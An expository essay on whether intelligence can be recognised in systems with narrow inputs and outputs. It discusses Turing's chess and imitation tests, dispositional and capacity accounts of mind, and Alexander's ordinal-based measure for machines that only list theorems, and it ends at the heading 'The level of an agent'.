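# Identifying intelligence from behaviour when a system has narrow inputs and outputs

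## What is being asked, and in what ways can a system be confined?

People usually judge whether something is intelligent by watching what it does in many different situations. That judgement gets harder when the thing can do very little, or only one kind of thing. It may then be unclear whether the word "intelligent" applies, and whether an observer could find out.

Three cases show the range of the problem. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines a machine that only lists theorems, in an empty room with nothing to perceive and no rewards to earn. A person with near-total paralysis may understand everything visitors say but be able to move only their eyes. A chess program only takes in positions and returns excellent moves. Most people would readily call the paralysed person intelligent. They would probably disagree about the chess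 program, and it is hard to guess what they would think of the machine in the room.

### What intelligence is, and how to detect it

What intelligence is and how an observer can detect it are separate questions. Psychologists have sometimes treated them as one, most bluntly Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes that line among its seventy or so definitions. Taken literally, Boring's definition implies that a person who cannot sit any test has no intelligence, or at best an undefined amount.

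Hans Eysenck, in the same collection, distinguishes three meanings of "intelligence". Intelligence A is the anatomy and physiology of the brain that underlie mental ability. Intelligence B is what shows in everyday behaviour, together with everything that affects how it shows. Intelligence C is the test score. Paralysis can reduce B and C to almost nothing while leaving most of A intact. The scheme is about brains and does not apply to machines as it stands, but the distinction between underlying mechanism, everyday behaviour and test score does.

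We can answer the question of what intelligence is without knowing how to detect it, and vice versa. Even if everyone agreed that intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, a doctor at the bedside would still need a way to give the patient a problem and get the solution back. Conversely, assayers could tell gold from brass long before anyone knew what gold is.

Existing definitions also don't settle whether to call a confined system intelligent. Legg and Hutter found that definitions commonly tie intelligence to success at goals in some environment, and to adapting when goals or environments change. The machine in the empty room has surroundings that never change and no goal that anyone could watch it reach, so these common elements don't clearly classify it.

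Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue that a definition of intelligence should mention only a system's inputs and outputs. They borrow the engineering distinction between black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without seeing inside the system, and white-box testing, in which the tester can see inside. A black-box test of intelligence is a behavioural test. They partly want to stop people from denying that a machine is intelligent merely because humans think differently.

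Even if Sritriratanarak and Garcia are right about what intelligence is, detecting it is a further problem. On their view, a system's intelligence depends on how it responds across possible inputs, but an observer sees only its responses to the inputs it actually received. If those are all chess positions, the observer has seen how the system responds to only a small part of the possible range. They also say that a system can be extremely skilled at one task and have no other intelligence at all.

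### Policies, environments and short programs

In formal work on this subject, a policy is the rule that determines an agent's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the latest reading is below 18 degrees follows a policy that ignores everything before that reading. An environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and, in formal models, rewards. If someone guesses coin tosses and wins a penny for each correct guess, the coin and the person paying out make up the environment. Each guess is an action, the face of the coin is an observation, and the penny or nothing is the reward.

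A brain, a program and a clerk with a rulebook can all have the same policy. A policy also covers situations that never arise. For example, a thermostat's policy specifies what it would do at minus forty, even in a house that never gets that cold.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The exact value depends somewhat on the programming language, and no procedure can calculate it for every object.

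A confined system can produce a great deal of output from very little machinery. A one-page program could generate enough theorems to fill a library. A short program can also be hard to work out from the outside. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number, even given something like a thousand years. There are about 10 quadrillion such numbers, and trying one every two seconds for a thousand years would cover fewer than two in every million. Turing was arguing against the claim that human behaviour follows no laws because nobody has found them, but his example works equally well against the idea that a long enough record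 must reveal the rule behind it.

### Ways for a channel to be narrow

A channel is the set of inputs a system can receive and outputs it can send, together with their order and timing. It can be narrow in several ways, which often occur together:

- Few bits may pass per exchange, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is low bandwidth. A patient who looks up for "yes" and down for "no" sends one bit at a time. The squeeze can be on one side only, since the same patient may hear whole sentences. Turing described the opposite squeeze: a pupil whom the teacher can reach only through rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem that way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore.
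- The channel may admit only one domain, meaning one kind of task or message. The chess program is the obvious example.
- There may be no input at all. Alexander's machine can go on producing theorems forever, but nobody can ask it anything.
- Outputs may have no effect on later inputs. In a written examination nothing the candidate writes in answer to question 3 changes question 7. In an oral one the examiner can chase a suspicious answer, which is why, as Turing noted, examiners use orals to find out whether someone has understood a thing or "learnt it parrot fashion".
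- The exchange may be short. Five minutes of conversation leaves most subjects untouched, however freely the two sides can talk.

Low bandwidth and a restricted domain are easy to confuse, but they limit a system in different ways. Low bandwidth slows communication. Five yes-or-no signals pick out one of 32 symbols, which is enough for the alphabet, a space and a little punctuation. A page of 3,000 characters therefore takes 15,000 signals, or about 21 hours if the patient makes one signal every five seconds, but that page could hold a proof, a joke or a complaint. Given enough time, a one-bit channel can carry any message that can be written down, provided that both sides know the code and the signals arrive in order. Most of the harm comes when low bandwidth is combined with a short session. In five minutes, the patient can send only 60 bits, or twelve letters.

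Observing a system for longer does not widen its domain. A chess player typically has about thirty legal moves mid-game, so each move carries about five bits, roughly as much as a letter in the code above and five times as much as one of the patient's answers. After ten thousand games, an observer might have two million bits and know a great deal about how the system plays chess, but almost nothing about whether it can do anything else.

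Two people playing chess could agree on a code in which moves stand for letters, and use it to send each other messages. The domain would then no longer be chess, although the board and pieces would be the same. So a domain depends on what the people at each end take the signals to mean, as well as on which signals the line can carry. A system can't get beyond chess in this way if it shares no code with the observer and the observer scores its moves only as chess.

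### Boxed agents and narrow systems

A system can send little for two different reasons. Something outside a boxed agent limits its contact with the world, whatever its abilities. A narrow system is limited by its own abilities and would do no more if released. The paralysed patient is boxed, because the limit lies in nerve and muscle, not intellect. The chess program is narrow, because it would still only play chess if it were connected to a keyboard and a camera. Alexander's machine could be either. He introduces it as an intelligent system that somebody has abandoned in a bleak room, which would make it boxed, but a simple, narrow program that listed the same theorems in the same order would leave the same printout.

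The central difficulty is that a boxed agent and a narrow system can have policies that agree in every situation the channel allows and differ in all others. A behavioural test run through that channel must then give both the same verdict, however much data it collects. Real pairs of systems will often also differ in some situations the channel allows, and longer observation may then distinguish them, though this isn't guaranteed.

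Turing tried something close to this. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) discusses an experiment at the end of Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. It uses a "paper machine", which is a set of written rules plus a person who carries them out strictly with pencil and paper. A weak chess player, C, sits in one room. A second weak player, A, sits in another with an operator working a paper machine that plays tolerable chess. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, with only the moves passing between the rooms, and has to say which it was. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment. The report ends there without giving any scores.

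Player A could presumably also hold a conversation and cook a meal, and the rules could do neither. When A is confined to moves, A is a boxed agent, while the rules are a narrow system. The choice of weak players matters, however, because records that look alike to a weak player may look different to an expert. Łupkowski takes the choice as a way to exclude experts, who would have spotted the machine fairly easily. Records that only some observers can tell apart are a milder problem than records that are identical.

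### The typed channel of the Turing test

Łupkowski argues that the chess experiment was the prototype of the Turing test, which Turing published two years later, in 1950. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The separate rooms and hidden identities are the same as in the chess experiment. The main difference is that the interrogator can raise any subject, whereas the earlier experiment was limited to chess. When a fellow guest on a 1952 radio broadcast asked whether the questions had to be sums, or whether he could ask the machine what it had eaten for breakfast, Turing replied, "Oh yes, anything."

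Turing deliberately made the channel narrow in some respects and wide in another. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the competitors, because Turing wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Competitors may boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. In a later text that Łupkowski quotes, Turing gave the same reason for having the answers typed, which is that typing removes irrelevant matters such as how faithfully a machine can imitate the human voice.

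This assumes that restricting the test to typed text excludes no part of intelligence. That seems safe for looks and voices. But someone who thinks manual skill is a form of intelligence, and not just a use of it, will say that Turing excluded some of what he meant to test.

The interrogator in Turing's test can still observe how long the respondent takes to answer. In one of his specimen exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and then gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Slowness and mistakes in arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, so a machine pretending to be a man has to fake them. Turing also limited the length of the questioning, at least in his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He offered this as a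 prediction about progress and did not set it as a pass mark.

Turing's test answers the question about detection. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, points out that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and such a machine would stand out in conversation and fail. Copeland compares passing the test to breathing spontaneously, which shows that a person is alive, although a person can be alive without it. Similarly, he considers passing "arguably" sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so failing does not show that a machine cannot think. Critics dispute even the sufficiency, with the example of a machine that reads its replies from a vast stored list.

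## Does intelligence lie in what a system does or in what it could do?

Suppose an engineer builds two machines from the same plans and loads them with the same programs and stored knowledge. She gives one a camera, a keyboard and a mechanical arm, and within a year it has learned Portuguese, repaired a bicycle and helped a neighbour with her taxes. She seals the other in a room from which it can send out only theorems. The two machines are identical when she shuts the door. At that moment, is the sealed machine as intelligent as the other?

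Suppose two machines are identical inside, but one is in a box that restricts its inputs and outputs. Most people would probably say that they are equally intelligent. Some accounts of intelligence imply otherwise, or imply this only after being modified. Since the machines are the same inside, if an account rates them differently, the difference must be due to the box.

### Counting only what a system does

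Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, defends a purely behavioural account. He counts a system as intelligent if it shows, "often enough", behaviour with four marks:

- It is general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances.
- It is flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, altered or uncertain.
- It is goal-directed, meaning appropriate in light of goals the system plausibly has.
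- It is adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of the system's earlier dealings with the world.

He takes the four marks from existing definitions, including those in Legg and Hutter's collection, and offers them as a working guide, not a definition of intelligence. He wants a notion that psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers can share, so it must not favour one species, origin or kind of mechanism. Behaviour is also fairly easy to observe. By behaviour he means overt behaviour, which excludes thinking that nobody can see.

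The words "often enough" exclude flukes. Coelho Mollo gives no number, doubts that anyone could, and leaves the matter to case-by-case judgement. But frequent success can't make up for a lack of generality, so a program that only recognises objects doesn't count as intelligent on his account, even if it does so in many scenes and rarely errs.

The free twin passes easily, but the boxed twin fails because it only prints theorems. Boxing also makes it unclear how to count intelligent behaviour. Suppose the engineer lets the boxed twin out for one hour a year, and it behaves brilliantly every time. It has behaved intelligently on every occasion it had, but for only about 0.01 per cent of the year. Counting by occasions seems fairer, but it already depends on what the system does when it gets the chance, which goes beyond its actual record.

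Coelho Mollo discusses confinement in a footnote on locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is aware but almost completely paralysed. He writes that when something permanently prevents an intelligent system from behaving, the case for calling it intelligent has to rest on other considerations. Examples are whether systems of its type typically behave intelligently, and whether there is reason to believe that it still has dispositions to behave but cannot show them. He expects any working guide to fail in some contrived or atypical cases. That is a fair defence against an imaginary machine that nobody could build. It is less convincing for paralysis, because paralysis is real and observers are most in doubt about confined systems.

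The appeal to type works well for the patient because doctors know how other people behave. It works for the boxed twin only because the engineer built a second machine. If she had built only one and sealed it away, the type's only member would never have done anything but print theorems. It would be odd if a machine's intelligence depended on whether its maker had built another. It's also unclear which type should count, since the boxed twin is both a machine built from those plans and a machine sealed in a room. Type looks more like evidence of intelligence than part of what intelligence is.

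In another footnote, Coelho Mollo allows a version of his account in terms of dispositions, at least if one follows the philosopher Barbara Vetter. She identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, so a fragile thing is one that can break. The traditional view adds a trigger, such as being struck, and calls a thing fragile if it would break when struck.

### Dispositions, and how a box can hide them

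Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known dispositional treatment of mind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* quotes him as holding that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". On Ryle's view, someone who calls a glass brittle says only that it breaks easily and does not name a hidden cause of its breaking. He likewise thought that people who judge a performance intelligent are asking about the performer's skills, habits and capacities, not about causes.

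If intelligence is a disposition, a system can have it while idle, just as a mathematician is still good at mathematics while asleep. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) also treats intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and points out that a student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen. On this account, the potential has to reach some minimum, so a rock, which has no potential to play tennis, does not count as a very bad tennis player.

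For the boxed twin, it matters whether the engineer has closed the input or the output. If she has closed the input, the twin is like a glass that nobody ever strikes, and it would still answer if a question reached it. If she has cut the output cable, questions arrive and nothing comes out, so "if someone asked, it would answer" is false. David Lewis stated a simple theory of dispositions in 1997, as a starting point for criticism. It says that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a certain stimulus if, and only if, it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. In the second case, this theory gives the wrong result.

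Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample. Barack and Jaegle credit masks to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, finks and reverse finks to C. B. Martin, and mimickers to Lewis. Each kind has a counterpart among machines with narrow inputs and outputs.

| Counterexample | Standard case | Counterpart in a sealed room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | Packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when someone strikes it | The machine works out an answer, but someone has cut the cable to its printer |
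| Fink | A live wire goes dead as soon as someone connects it to a battery | Opening the door sets off a device that erases the machine's memory |
| Reverse fink | A dead wire goes live as soon as someone connects it to a battery | An empty machine downloads a capable program the moment it goes online |
| Mimicker | A styrofoam cup is not fragile, but a person who hates styrofoam destroys it whenever someone strikes it | A bare terminal replies sensibly because a person next door types the answers |

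What a system would do if released is only a rough guide to what it is now. In the cut-cable and memory-eraser cases, the machine in the room is intelligent, but questioning the first or releasing the second would not produce a sensible reply. In the download and hidden-typist cases, sensible replies would come even though nothing in the room is intelligent. The distinction between a boxed agent and a narrow system relies on this guide, so it needs the proviso that the release leaves the system's insides unchanged.

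One attempted repair builds such a proviso into the theory by requiring the thing to have some further property and keep it long enough for the response to occur. Martin objected that things can go wrong in innumerable ways, and that the further property is usually made broad enough to cover them by saying that the thing remains disposed to give the response. That makes the analysis circular. The circularity matters less if the aim is only to judge one machine, because the engineer can specify which circuits and stored contents must stay unchanged while she opens the door.

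Barack and Jaegle resist the fink cases in another way. They say first that actual wires contain no such devices. But some security hardware does erase its contents when someone opens the case, and people routinely pack glasses to protect them. Their more useful point is that adding such a device produces a different system, which lacks the disposition. On their view, the machine by itself is disposed to converse after release, but the machine plus the eraser is not. The verdict depends on whether the eraser is part of the machine.

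### Adding a limb and adding a skill

If a system's internals must stay fixed, a change lets the system use abilities it already has when it alters only the system's connection to the world. Repairing the printer cable does this for the boxed twin. Changing how a system works out what to do makes it a different system. If the engineer adds a language program to a chess program, the result can talk, but that doesn't show that the chess program could already talk.

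Block points out that surgeons might, in some possible world, have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that does not make the actual Carter able to become pregnant. Counting every ability a thing could possibly come to exercise as one it already has would give it far too many abilities. Anyone who restates Coelho Mollo's account in terms of what a system can do therefore has to limit which possibilities count.

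The example also shows that "organs are outside, programs are inside" fails as a general rule, since a womb is an organ and adding one would add a capacity. Whether a part is only an outlet depends on the capacity in question. A patient who cannot speak may keep the full ability to follow an argument, because that ability does not lie in the mouth, but the ability to play tennis lies partly in the arm. People who regard manual skill as a form of intelligence will therefore say that the mechanical arm gave the free twin some intelligence as well as an outlet for it.

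A system also needs practice to use new outputs. A patient has to learn a code before she can spell words with her eyes, and learning it changes her. It still seems right to say that the code freed her, because she learned it with abilities she already had. But if every such change counted as freeing, a newborn baby would already have every skill it could ever learn. Most people would say that the baby can learn Portuguese, but not that it can speak it. A system's behaviour in the first hour after it is freed mostly shows the skills it already had, while its behaviour over the following years mostly shows how well it learns.

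A year after the door closed, the twins are no longer identical, because only one of them has been exposed to Portuguese. A question in Portuguese would show that the boxed twin knows less, but not that it was ever worse at learning. Whether it is still as good at learning depends on whether a year of printing theorems has changed the machinery it learns with, which no definition can settle.

The size of the addition gives a rough check on how much of the new behaviour came from the system itself. The eye code would fit on a postcard, and a patient who has learned it can hold a conversation about anything. The code is too small to contain the conversation, so most of it must have come from her. The check can mislead when the addition is itself a program, since a short learning program may pick up a great many skills over a few years of experience. The inference is safest when the addition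 is a plain convention and the new behaviour follows soon after.

### Capacities

By intelligence, Block means the possession of thought or reason, not the quality in which one person exceeds another. He begins with the crude idea that being intelligent just is passing the Turing test, which makes it absurd to ask whether a system failed for some irrelevant reason. He then defines intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, which a system may still have if it fails a test on a bad day. But Block, who wrote before the literature on masks and finks, holds that a paralysed person is not disposed to respond at all. To allow for paralysis and brains in vats, he replaces "disposition" with "capacity".

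To a first approximation, he describes a disposition by a list of conditionals about inputs and outputs:

*if input i₁ occurs, the system emits output o₁; if input i₂ occurs, it emits o₂; and so on.*

For a capacity, he adds an internal state to each condition:

*if the system is in state sₐ and input iₐ occurs, it emits output oₐ; and so on.*

In people, the internal states would include suitable beliefs and desires, working organs for sensing and responding, and no curare, a paralysing poison, in the blood. In a machine, they might just be intact fuses. The paralysed person does not respond, but she would if her organs worked, so she has the capacity. Both twins have it too, and the box no longer makes a difference.

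Part of this change may seem unnecessary now that philosophers recognise masks, because a paralysed patient can have a masked disposition to respond, just as the packed glass is still fragile. But Block's version also covers a machine whose program makes it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. Nothing outside this machine is interfering with it. It is not disposed to answer, given what it believes, but it could answer if it believed something else.

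Block admits that the account is sketchy. One gap is that it doesn't specify which internal states the conditions may include. The conditional "If the chess program contained a program for conversation and someone greeted it, it would reply" has the right form, but the chess program still has no capacity to converse. Block's remark about Carter rules such cases out without giving a test for them. A natural restriction, which Block does not state, is that the added state may switch an ability on but must not supply it. An intact fuse meets this restriction, but a conversation program does not, because it supplies the ability to converse.

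Barack and Jaegle object instead that having a capacity implies success, while intelligence comes in degrees. Someone who makes misshapen pancakes has some potential as a pancake-maker, but a strict judge would say he lacks the capacity to make pancakes. Barack and Jaegle accept that the two notions may agree if the standard for success is low enough, so the dispute seems to be mostly about how high that standard should be.

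Strict behaviourists may object that Block has given up their position by mentioning internal states at all. He replies that this only helps his case, since he wants to show that behaviourism fails even if it makes that concession to its opponents. He argues that a capacity for sensible behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, giving the example of a machine that reads its replies from a stored list. He uses paralysis to support a separate claim, that a system can be intelligent without being disposed to behave intelligently.

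### Minds that do not show

Some philosophers identify mental states with whatever internal states normally cause behaviour. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compares pain to a disease. After researchers found the virus that causes polio, doctors said that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. They were using "polio" to mean whatever normally caused the symptoms, and that cause can be present without them. Putnam thinks pain is related to wincing and crying out in the same way.

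Putnam supports this with a story in stages. A community of "super-spartans" disapproves of showing pain, and its adults train themselves until they never wince or scream, though they still mention their pains in pleasant voices. After millions of years, their children are born already speaking the language and sharing the ideology, so even infants don't cry. Finally, in what he calls the X-world, people stop admitting to pain and pretend not to know the word, though they are often in agony and know it. If the story makes sense, nothing about a person's behaviour follows from "he is in pain" alone, not even what he would normally do.

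A behaviourist may reply that the story is untestable, since by hypothesis the X-worlders behave exactly like people who have never felt pain. Putnam answers that only their overt behaviour is the same, and that investigators could look at their brains. Matching pain to some electrical pattern in ordinary human brains would not be enough, because X-worlders might be different. But suppose scientists found brain waves that a simple scheme decoded into coherent English, and in ordinary humans this text always matched what the person was thinking. If X-worlders' waves also decoded, and read like the thoughts of people hiding pain, the only likely explanation would be that they were in pain and hiding it. Putnam compares this to how astronomers know from lines in the sun's light that it contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there. He allows that later evidence could overturn the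 conclusion, for instance a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating about having fooled the visitors with the first.

Putnam's X-worlders hide their pain but not their intelligence. They know the multiplication table, hold political opinions and keep up a lifelong pretence, all of which show that they can think. For the case to match, they would have to hide that too. Block's unwilling machine does hide it, and could do so just by staying as inert as a brick, which is far easier than the great self-control needed to behave like a person with no pain.

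Block concludes that Putnam's argument about pain applies only partly to intelligence. A system may be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently, as someone may be in pain without being disposed to show it. The argument applies less easily to the reverse case. A person who isn't in pain can pretend to be, but it's hard to see how an unintelligent thing could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, since pretending that well would seem to take intelligence.

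*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* sets out a behaviourist answer to Putnam's super-spartans. On its reading, most behaviourists did not claim that everyone in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. They made the weaker claim that two people in different states of mind must differ somewhere in their dispositions to behave, and that an investigator could find the difference. Putnam imagines a super-spartan who abandons the ideology and begins to wince, and he thinks it absurd that the whole community's pain should depend on this one man having lived. That objection has force against anyone who counts only actual behaviour, but less against someone who counts dispositions, because the unconverted would wince too if they changed their minds. The behaviourist answer seems to work well for intelligence, since a machine that hides its cleverness differs from a stupid one in what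 it would do if it came to think differently.

In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson imagines "weather watchers", creatures that are rooted to the spot and deeply interested in the weather. They have thoughts, hopes and sensations, but no disposition to behave in any way at all. The example fits his view that all the main candidates for mental phenomena are "in the head". A locked-in patient would speak if her nerves recovered, whereas the weather watchers never had the means of acting or any tendency to act. Giving one of them an arm would not enable it to act unless it also gained whatever turns a wish into a movement.

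Suppose a weather watcher expects rain whenever the wind turns west, is wrong several times, and works out that the rain comes only when the pressure also falls. Many people would call that intelligent. It shows something like Coelho Mollo's flexibility and adaptivity, but in thought rather than action. A follower of Ryle might still explain this intelligence in terms of dispositions by including more than dispositions to act. Owens (2014), who argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist, defends an account that includes dispositions to act, think and feel. The weather watcher is disposed to expect rain when the wind turns west, which would be enough on this account. But appealing to a disposition to think well doesn't explain what thinking is, and no behavioural test can detect such a disposition.

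Someone could also reject the story. A hope for sunshine and a dread of it normally lead a creature to do different things, and it isn't obvious how they would differ in a creature that never does anything. Strawson's sympathisers can reply that the two feel different, or that they connect with different thoughts. The doubt is strongest for desires and feelings, and seems weaker for the reasoning about wind and pressure, which could be good or bad whatever the creature wanted. But Strawson stipulates that the weather watchers think, so the story cannot show that such creatures could exist. At most it shows that the ordinary idea of intelligence does not include a disposition to behave. The boxed twin is a much less extreme case, since an arm and a keyboard would be enough to let it act.

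### Is the setting part of what is intelligent?

Barack and Jaegle hold that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include surroundings, tools and other agents. They therefore reject the assumption, shared by every account so far, that the twin itself is the thing that is or isn't intelligent. Their model is a simple circuit of a battery, a wire and a socket. The whole circuit is disposed to light a bulb that someone screws in, but no single part or pair of parts is, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit.

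Barack and Jaegle then borrow the character Otto from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and wants to walk from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan. He turns more or less at random, but the regular street grid limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. A second man, Notto, has the same disease but carries a notebook of directions and gets there efficiently. A third, Wotto, loses his phone on a hike in the woods and can only wander. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the notebook and even the street grid are parts of the system that navigates.

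Their argument depends on the claim that there can't be what they call an autofink, a system that has a disposition but, simply by being as it is, stops the disposition from showing. If a system never shows a disposition under the right stimulus, and nothing has been added to interfere, then either it lacks the disposition or the disposition really belongs to some larger system. Agents generally fail at their tasks without their contexts, so the disposition must belong to the agent in its context.

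On this view, the engineer made two different systems, twin-with-workshop and twin-with-room, rather than just hiding one twin's intelligence. The first system does better on most tasks. Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons relative to a task and a measure, such as how often Otto reaches the museum with and without a notebook, but they deny that there is a general scale for ranking agents apart from their settings.

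They consider an objection they call profound. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant, so it's unclear why Manhattan should be part of the system that navigates. They answer that a feature of the context belongs to the intelligent system only if it matters for some types of task but not all. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so oxygen isn't part of the system. They don't claim that this rule settles every case.

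The rule may imply, strangely, that partly confining a system in a box changes what is intelligent, while totally confining it does not. Almost every task requires some way of taking things in and sending things out, so a working channel seems more like oxygen than like a notebook, and the rule would place it outside the intelligent system. A box that blocks everything would then leave the system the same but deprive it of something it needs, as darkness does to a plant. A box that lets through only theorems favours one type of task, so it may count as part of the system.

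Barack and Jaegle also answer the objection that every change of setting, even from morning to evening, creates a new system that can't be compared with the old one. They reply that some features are like the variables in an equation, which can change while the curve stays the same, and others are like the parameters, which determine the curve. They don't say which features are which, so their theory doesn't yet settle whether sealing a door changes a variable or a parameter, and therefore whether boxing produces a new bearer of intelligence.

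They cite research on animals. Experimenters long failed to credit animals with sophisticated cognition because they tested them in settings very unlike the ones the animals had adapted to. This shows that performance depends heavily on setting, but not that the ability belongs to animal and setting together. The natural description is that the researchers missed an ability the animals had all along, which fits a masked disposition at least as well.

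The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Barack and Jaegle take an agent to be, at a minimum, a policy and the apparatus that carries it out, and the twins have the same policy and apparatus on the day the door closes. A defender of capacities uses "intelligent" for what the twins have in common, while Barack and Jaegle use it for something that also depends on the room.

### The purpose of the judgement

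One response is that the right sense of "intelligence" depends on why somebody is asking. Coelho Mollo takes a similar view of his own account. He would set the threshold for intelligence wherever it is most useful to researchers, and he cares more about whether the notion is fruitful than about whether it matches anyone's intuitions.

A firm that wants its tax returns done by Friday can reasonably judge a system by what it does in its actual setting. The boxed twin is no use to the firm, however able it is. A doctor deciding whether to explain an operation to a silent patient needs to know what the patient can understand, and should not judge that by the patient's silence alone. A school deciding whether to buy its pupils notebooks should consider pupil and notebook together, as Barack and Jaegle would.

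Once the purpose has fixed a sense of intelligence, whether the twins are equally intelligent depends on the facts, not on taste. They have the same capacities on the day the door closes and different records a year later, regardless of who is asking or why. It is a mistake to use evidence for one sense to settle a question about another. For example, a patient's poor record should not be treated as a finding about what she can understand.

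What a machine is disposed to do now can also differ from what it would do after release, and which matters depends on the assessor's purpose. A guard deciding whether to open the door needs to know what the machine will do afterwards. An empty machine that will download a capable program as soon as it goes online matters to him as much as one that is already capable, whereas a machine whose memory will vanish when the door opens can do little after release. Someone deciding whether to ask that machine for help with a proof needs to know what it can do now, and should ask before the door opens.

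## Can the intelligence of a system that only utters theorems be measured?

Alexander argues that we can measure the intelligence of a machine that only prints theorems in an empty room from its printout alone, even though almost no ordinary intelligence test works on it. He gives each machine a level on an infinite scale, according to how far it gets in naming larger and larger infinite numbers, and proves a theorem about when one machine must rank above another. He also describes an experiment that would turn an ordinary agent into a machine of this kind.

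### Knowledge in place of action

Earlier formal measures, including Legg and Hutter's, score a system by the rewards its actions earn across many environments. Alexander's agents take no actions and earn no rewards, so he measures what they know. He treats each agent only as the set of statements it knows in one formal language.

These idealised agents have had all eternity to think, so an agent that knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. It knows every truth of logic, and everything it knows is true. Its one limit is that it is mechanical, meaning some computer program could list exactly the statements it knows. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, likens this kind of simplification to the frictionless plane in physics. He accepts that a single scale leaves things out, since one agent may be cleverer than another in some ways and less clever in others, but the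 same is true of IQ, which psychologists still use.

The scale consists of ordinals, which continue past all the ordinary whole numbers. Alexander explains this choice with a series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before. If levels are ordinary numbers and each significant improvement adds at least one point, the series must eventually overtake every other agent, because adding one repeatedly eventually passes any number. He thinks this result comes from the number system and has nothing to do with intelligence. A master agent could spend eternity designing better and better sub-agents while deliberately keeping all of them below itself. To rank the master above all of them, the scale needs a position that comes after infinitely many others.

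The argument works only if each improvement adds at least a fixed amount. Otherwise, levels could rise forever through 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on without reaching a master's level of 1. But a second reason to use ordinals is that no sequence of them can decrease forever, and his main results depend on this.

### Ordinals as programs that print programs

Ordinals mark positions in a line. The first are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The position after all of these is ω (omega), the smallest infinite ordinal, and after it come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The line goes up without end, but any sequence of steps down it is finite. The first step down from ω must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

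Alexander builds ordinals out of computer programs whose only activity is to print other programs. A program is a code for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a code. The ordinal it codes is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything it prints. The first few work like this:

- **0.** The program "End" stops at once and prints nothing. None of its outputs fails to be a code, because it has no outputs, so it is a code. With no ordinals to exceed, it codes the smallest ordinal there is, 0.
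- **1.** The program "Print 'End'" prints the text of the first program and stops. Its only output is a code for 0, so it codes the smallest ordinal greater than 0.
- **2.** The next program prints the text of the program for 1 and stops. The smallest ordinal greater than 1 is 2.
- **ω.** This program starts with the text "End", prints it, wraps it in a print command, prints the result, wraps that, and continues forever. Its outputs are codes for 0, 1, 2 and every other finite number. The smallest ordinal greater than all of them is ω.
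- **ω + 1.** This program prints the text of the program for ω and stops. It prints only one thing, but that thing is a code for ω, so it codes the next ordinal up.

A program's ordinal therefore has little to do with the length of its output. For example, the program for ω + 1 prints a single text but has a higher ordinal than a program that never stops printing.

The same method gives ω + 2 and ω + 3, but it is quicker to start the endless loop with the program for ω in place of "End". The resulting program prints codes for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, so it codes ω · 2. Starting the loop with that program gives ω · 3. A program that writes all of these programs codes ω². Much further up is ε₀ (epsilon zero), the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. At several points, repeating the last method is no longer enough, and the programmer has to see the whole pattern and go beyond it. Alexander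 conjectures that each such jump takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before. He suggests observing people's brains while they write these programs, to see which regions become active as the ordinals grow.

Under the definition, nothing counts as a code unless the rule requires it. This excludes a program that prints its own text. The program would be a code if its output were a code, but its output is the program itself, so the rule never establishes that either is a code.

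No program can print all the codes and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a code, because it prints only codes, so it would have to print itself. Its ordinal would then have to be greater than itself. However high a machine ranks on this scale, some codes lie beyond it.

### The level of an agent

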